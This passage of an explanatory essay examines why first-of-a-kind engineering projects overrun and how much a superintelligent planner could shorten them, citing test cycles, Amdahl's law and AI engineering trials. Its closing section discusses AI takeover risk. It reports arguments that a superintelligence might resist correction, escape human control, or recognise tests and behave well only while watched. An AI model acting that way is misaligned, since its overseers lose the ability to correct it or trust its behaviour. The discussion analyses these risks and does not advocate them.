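Neither theory covers every institutional cause. Andalib and Mills cite research that found larger overruns in election periods, apparently because politicians hurry projects to win votes. Of the 108 studies they reviewed, only 15 examined how causes affect one another. Fourteen of them derived the links from earlier literature, expert judgement or logic rather than from data.

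Statistical models can make weak evidence of this kind look precise. Andalib and Mills describe a regression on data from a table of random numbers, which started with 30 variables and 31 observations. It seemed to explain 85% of the variation and to identify eight significant causes.

### Why the shares do not add up

Even with perfect data, it may be impossible to divide an overrun into separate shares for each cause, because causes can multiply each other's effects. Suppose the labour for a concrete wall should cost $10 million, but a late safety rule doubles the wall's volume and poor planning triples the hours needed for each cubic metre. The labour then costs 2 × 3 × $10 million, or $60 million, an overrun of $50 million.

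Without the new rule, the wall would have cost $30 million, a saving of $30 million. With good planning, it would have cost $20 million, a saving of $40 million. The savings add up to $70 million, 140% of the overrun, because both include the cost of doing the extra work inefficiently.

For their containment model, Eash-Gates and colleagues used a method that makes the shares total 100%. If a cost rises from C₁ to C₂, and one of the factors multiplied together to give that cost rises from r₁ to r₂, the contribution of that factor is:

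Contribution = (C₂ − C₁) / ln(C₂ / C₁) × ln(r₂ / r₁)

For the wall, the first term is 50 / ln 6, or about $27.9 million. The rule contributes 27.9 × ln 2, or $19 million (39%), and poor planning contributes 27.9 × ln 3, or $31 million (61%). These figures divide the $50 million consistently between the two causes, but fixing either cause alone would save more than its share.

The published shares also have different denominators, so averaging them would not give a meaningful institutional share. The 72% for indirect costs is a share of a rise in cost over 11 years, and the 48% for rework is a share of the gap between a good project and a typical one. RAND's two-thirds for decisions includes the cost of buying more weapons. The quarter it attributed to outside events for process plants is a share of the error in estimates.

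For a single project, it is more useful to estimate what one change would have saved if everything else had stayed the same. An AP1000 owner could estimate how much it would have saved on interest and idle labour by finishing the pump tests before pouring concrete, then subtract the cost of waiting.

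## Whether a superintelligence would avoid these failures

How much a superintelligent planner would save on a first-of-a-kind project depends on what takes up the time. Engineers on a new design spend some of their time thinking, which a faster mind could shorten, and some of it building test hardware, running it and waiting for results.

### The test-cycle model

A simple model separates the two:

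Total time = W / s + n × c

W is the number of years human engineers would spend thinking, and s is how many times faster the planner thinks. The project needs n test cycles, one after another, and each takes c years. A cycle includes making or changing the hardware and then running it.

Suppose a project needs six years of human thinking and four test cycles of one year each.

| Planner | Thinking | Testing | Total |
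|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 6 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Thinks 10 times faster | 0.6 years | 4 years | 4.6 years |
| Thinks 100 times faster | 0.06 years | 4 years | 4.06 years |
| Thinks infinitely fast | 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Infinitely fast, needs half the cycles | 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Infinitely fast, half the cycles, each half as long | 0 | 1 year | 1 year |

The first tenfold increase in speed more than halves the total time, but the next saves only about six months. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, a limit computer designers call Amdahl's law.

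The model leaves out financing and politics, and its engineers do no thinking while a test runs. If they did half their thinking during the tests, the human project would take seven years, and infinitely fast thinking would save only three. Most of the disagreement about superintelligence and engineering is therefore about how much it could reduce n and c.

### How much one test can teach

A planner that learned more from each test would need fewer tests. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for this in *That Alien Message*, a story on Read the Sequences. In the story, a civilisation of very clever people receives a picture of about four million bits from another universe, then another picture every ten years. They work out much of that universe's physics from the first few.

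Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities.

By that limit, four pass-or-fail tests can distinguish at most 2^4, or 16, explanations of a fault. Engineers would need at least ten such tests to distinguish 1,000 equally likely explanations. But a pump with 200 sensors produces far more than one bit per run, so a planner that chose the right sensors and understood all the readings might find the fault in a single run.

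A computational physicist who writes as titotal replies that the data must also be the right kind. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder, so no amount of webcam video would reveal the attraction. To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with very heavy balls and shield it from the air. Extra frames also add little, because the 2,001st frame of a falling apple mostly repeats what the first 2,000 showed.

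Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the right theory would be on the list, and titotal accepts that an AI with the same experimental results could reach the known laws of physics much faster than people did. Having the right explanation on the list is useful to an engineer. Monju's designers could have checked the temperature probe by calculation if they had thought of back-and-forth vibration. But at Taishan, a planner might have listed broken fuel springs as a danger and still needed measurements to know how long they would last.

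A superintelligence that learned more from each plant than people do could build its second and later plants for less, but not its first. If it learned as much from one plant as people learn from ten, then at a learning rate of 20% its second plant could cost as much as their eleventh, about 46% of the cost of the first.

### Designs that tolerate ignorance

A planner can also avoid some tests by choosing a design that works whatever the unknown value is. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, built a method around this idea and called it exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains that the method resembles the first, conceptual stage of ordinary design, but aims to find a lower limit on what future technology could do, using known physics and assuming better manufacturing.

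Drexler's model for the method is the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, according to Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains:

Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

To reach orbit, a rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second of speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre per second, which raises that ratio to about 12,000. Hydrogen and oxygen would therefore remain the better choice whatever engineers later discovered about valves or pumps.

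Drexler, as quoted by Farnam Street, says a complex system is predictable when its parts are well understood, its design margins are generous, and engineers can test its modules separately. He also distinguishes alternatives in design from those in science, since an engineer with three possible motors needs only one to work, while at least two of three competing scientific explanations must be wrong.

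Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat his calculation in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. In it, a machine has five essential parts, and engineers have ten independent options for each part, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that all ten options fail for a given part is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, so the chance that every part has at least one working option is (1 − 0.001)^5, or about 99.5%.

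By this calculation, a working combination probably exists, but engineers still have to find it. If they work on all five parts in parallel and test one option for each part at a time, they will need about four rounds of tests on average. Testing all 50 options at once would take one round. The calculation assumes that the options fail independently. If there is a 20% chance that some unknown effect defeats all ten motors, the chance of success falls to about 80%. Parts that pass separate tests can also fail when combined.

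Nanotechnology shows that such arguments are of little use for predicting timing. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* argued that an assembler, a molecular machine that builds products by putting molecules in place, was feasible because every design problem had several solutions, but it did not choose among them. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought one might take 10 to 20 years to develop, while most estimates ranged from 10 to 40. Nobody had built one by 2026. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a critic of Drexler's approach accepts that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, since living cells already do something similar, but thinks the open question is how to do it in practice.

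Margins also cost money. A superintelligence could make every pipe twice as thick, but the plant might then be too expensive to build. It would save the most money where it could tell which few margins mattered.

### Perfect memory and parallel work

Many of the faults in the breeder reactors and chemical plants had already happened elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, describes several advantages that could help a digital planner avoid such repeats. It could hold far more in memory than a person, copy itself with all its experience, and share what one copy learned with the rest. When Superphénix's storage drum leaked, nobody on hand knew how to open the drum's database. A planner that had stored a copy of itself from its time on the design team would have known how.

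Memory helps only if someone recorded the information and the planner has access to it. The files behind RAND's study, for example, were confidential. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) predicts that AI will find many useful results that lie unnoticed in the scientific literature, because no human can read all of it. But it also says that much practical knowledge exists only in people's heads, and that a computer can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

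Thousands of copies could also check thousands of drawings at once for clashes between pipes and walls. This could have helped finish the drawings for Olkiluoto and Flamanville before construction began.

Physical tests can run in parallel too, if there is enough equipment. Suppose each pump design has a 30% chance of passing a one-year test. Testing one design at a time takes 3.3 years on average. Testing ten designs at once gives a 97% chance that at least one passes after one year, but the owner has to pay for ten pumps and ten test loops.

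Parallel tests don't help when one fault hides another. If a pump's bearing fails after an hour, engineers can't learn how its impeller behaves after 1,000 hours until they fix the bearing. Parallel tests also can't replace ageing, because running 100 fuel rods for a week each doesn't show what happens to one rod after two years. Engineers sometimes speed up ageing with heat. If a reaction's speed doubles with every 10°C rise, a test at 40°C above normal would simulate two years of ageing in about six and a half weeks. But the extra heat may also start a different reaction, and engineers need to understand the material well to know whether it has.

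### Robots and more equipment

More test loops require more factories and workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could supply both. In their account, AI first directs human workers. Later, robots build more robots and factories without human labour, and eventually the machines work with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether output could eventually double every week.

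Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a more cautious calculation. He used US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumed that robots did all the work. Output could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Getting started would be slower, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time.

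Nautilus argued against earlier forecasts of this kind on the grounds that robot factories also need mines, components and approved plans, so the change would take decades. Binder's tables already include the mines and components, and mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would hardly slow growth. The need for approval is a stronger objection. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but thinks some country would always allow it.

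Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that robot production was doubling about every three years on average. Production could not grow much faster until new factories opened. A shortage of precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output.

Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, so it describes making more of what factories already make. It is relevant to first-of-a-kind projects mainly through the supply of equipment. A company with cheap robot labour could build ten test loops instead of one, and make replacement parts in weeks instead of months. The first factory to run without people would also be a first-of-a-kind project, with the usual risks.

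### Limits outside the planner

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, listed five things that limit the returns to intelligence. He was writing mainly about biology and medicine, but all five also apply to engineering.

| Amodei's limit | Example from engineering |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Stored bales of corn stalks take a winter to decay |
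| Missing data | Nobody had measured how wet bales moved through full-size machines |
| Systems too complex or chaotic to predict | Tiny bumps grow on a fusion capsule as it implodes |
| Human laws, habits and institutions | Hinkley Point C needed thousands of changes to meet British rules |
| Physical laws | Sodium reacts with water |

Amodei still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, because over time an intelligent system can find ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing faster experiments. In the test-cycle model, a tenfold speedup would finish the ten-year project in one year. Thinking alone could not achieve that because the tests take four years, so the planner would also have to cut them to one year or less.

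Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more doubtful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies learn to use a technology through real-world feedback, which arrives slowly when mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to build a safety record on real roads before they could expand.

Statistics explain part of this delay. If a component runs for T years without failing, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/T a year. To show that a pump fails less than once in 100 years, they need 300 years of running without a failure. Four pumps running at once would take 75 years, and 100 would take three. A superintelligence could shorten the testing by proving from physics that certain failures cannot happen, but the regulator would have to trust the proof.

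The DeepMind report lists seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence: a shortage of training data, the cost of chips and energy, limits of current neural networks, research that gets harder over time, difficulty forming new concepts, difficulty evaluating systems that outperform people, and deliberate slowdowns. These are obstacles to AI progress, but several would also affect an AI working as an engineer. A system that had learned mainly from human concepts might struggle with an effect nobody had yet described, such as whatever caused the power drops at Phénix. Keeping up progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so an AI planner may need much of its extra ability just to maintain the current pace.

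Genewein and colleagues also suggest remedies for most of these obstacles. For instance, better AI could design more efficient experiments. They say the size of each effect is an open question, but they are firm that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for physical experiments, and that nobody can speed up manufacturing without limit.

### Epoch AI's proposal

Both sides usually argue about technology in general, though a new battery and a fusion plant need very different tests. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers estimate development times for particular technologies, in three steps:

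1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need.

Suppose AI workers must develop a sealed coolant pump for a large reactor, and the pump has to run for 5,000 hours without a fault. They match the best human engineers and think 100 times faster, but they have today's factories and test loops. If people would need three years of thinking and three test cycles, each with five months to make parts and seven months for the full run, the human project would take six years. The AI workers would need about three years, nearly all of it for tests. If robots could make the parts in one month, the total would fall to about two years. Anyone who expects a faster result has to explain which cycle the AI could skip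 or shorten.

One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done this work. Epoch AI replies that most of them have studied economic growth as a whole, or designed future technologies without saying what AI would contribute. The only public example it found that does both is Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build, which might double in size within weeks.

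Others object that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI notes that Tsiolkovsky published his rocket calculations 41 years before a rocket reached space, and that Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. It acknowledges that it picked successful predictions and that the failed ones might look much worse.

The last objection is that nobody can model a mind far better than their own. Epoch AI replies that this isn't necessary, because if a billion AI workers at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But this argument gives only an upper limit on the time needed. If the expert-level workers would need 30 years, a superintelligence might still find a shortcut, and the estimate can only show where to look for it.

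The proposal is useful because it forces people to state their assumptions, but its results will probably be too optimistic. Each result would be an early estimate for a first-of-a-kind project that nobody has designed in detail. It could easily leave out test cycles, just as the early cost estimates in RAND's study left things out. A careful forecaster would add an allowance based on past projects.

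### AI in engineering in 2025 and 2026

Current AI systems are not superintelligent, but engineers have begun to use them in the kinds of projects that often overrun. Most of the evidence from nuclear construction comes from company announcements. In 2025, Westinghouse and Google reported that an AI system had generated and improved work packages for building AP1000 modules. The trial used a computer model and did not measure savings on a building site. The same year, the software company Palantir and a start-up called The Nuclear Company announced a system to track parts, drawings and schedules during construction, with planned spending of about $100 million over five years. Such a system could help with the missing materials and clashes between crews that slowed earlier projects, but its value will remain unproven until a reactor built with it is finished.

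Idaho National Laboratory and Amazon agreed in 2025 to develop digital models of small reactors. The laboratory also began working with Microsoft on software that assembles the long safety documents needed for a licence, which people then check. Faster drafting saves thinking time, but it does not supply missing test results, and the regulator still has to review the documents.

Automated laboratories offer better measurements because robots can run and record many small experiments. Researchers at North Carolina State University reported in 2025 that their system collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods by measuring chemical reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an AI model had designed more than 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making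 a protein by 40%. The work still took six successive rounds, each with thousands of reactions. The companies measured the result themselves, for one protein, and people helped to run the laboratory.

An earlier case shows why outside checks matter. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had made no new materials. They attributed the error partly to software that had misread the X-ray measurements.

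AI has advanced much further in fields where a computer can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues' list of the most impressive recent results includes mathematical proofs, faster algorithms and a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. It also includes improvements to chip circuits and a search for new uses of existing drugs, but no power station, chemical plant or other large machine. The AI-designed rocket engine and radio circuits that worked in tests were small.

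*The Platform*, from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that AI can eventually speed up all five stages of putting a technology into use: design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. So far the clearest gains are in design and in small, fast experiments. Development still requires repeatedly testing and changing the design, which takes years for a full-size plant.

### Superintelligence as a first-of-a-kind project

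The first superintelligence would be a first-of-a-kind project, built by humans, at least at the start. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this is the main danger. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures. But a superintelligence with harmful goals might stop anyone from correcting it, so its builders would have to get its goals right on the first real attempt. Until then, they could test only weaker systems that were unable to take control.

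Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, all of which often go wrong. Nobody can repair a probe by hand after launch. A reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a secure computer system has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for the one case the designers forgot.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that the first attempt with a sufficiently powerful system has to succeed, but argues that developers can learn useful things beforehand by studying how weaker systems go wrong, creating small failures on purpose and using AI to help with the research. The Webb telescope similarly succeeded at its first trial in space after years of tests on the ground.

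The engineering record partly supports each side. Early tests are useful when they include whatever will cause trouble at full scale. Abengoa's long pilot programme did not reveal how difficult it would be to handle bales at commercial scale. For an AI system, the condition missing from tests might be a real opportunity to escape human control, which developers cannot safely provide. Unlike industrial equipment, an AI system could also recognise a test and behave well only until it was over.

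The time between generations also matters. Suppose developers need four six-month rounds of tests to understand how one generation of AI goes wrong. If they start training a new generation every six months, three more will be under way before they finish learning from the first. France similarly approved Superphénix before it had learned much from Phénix.
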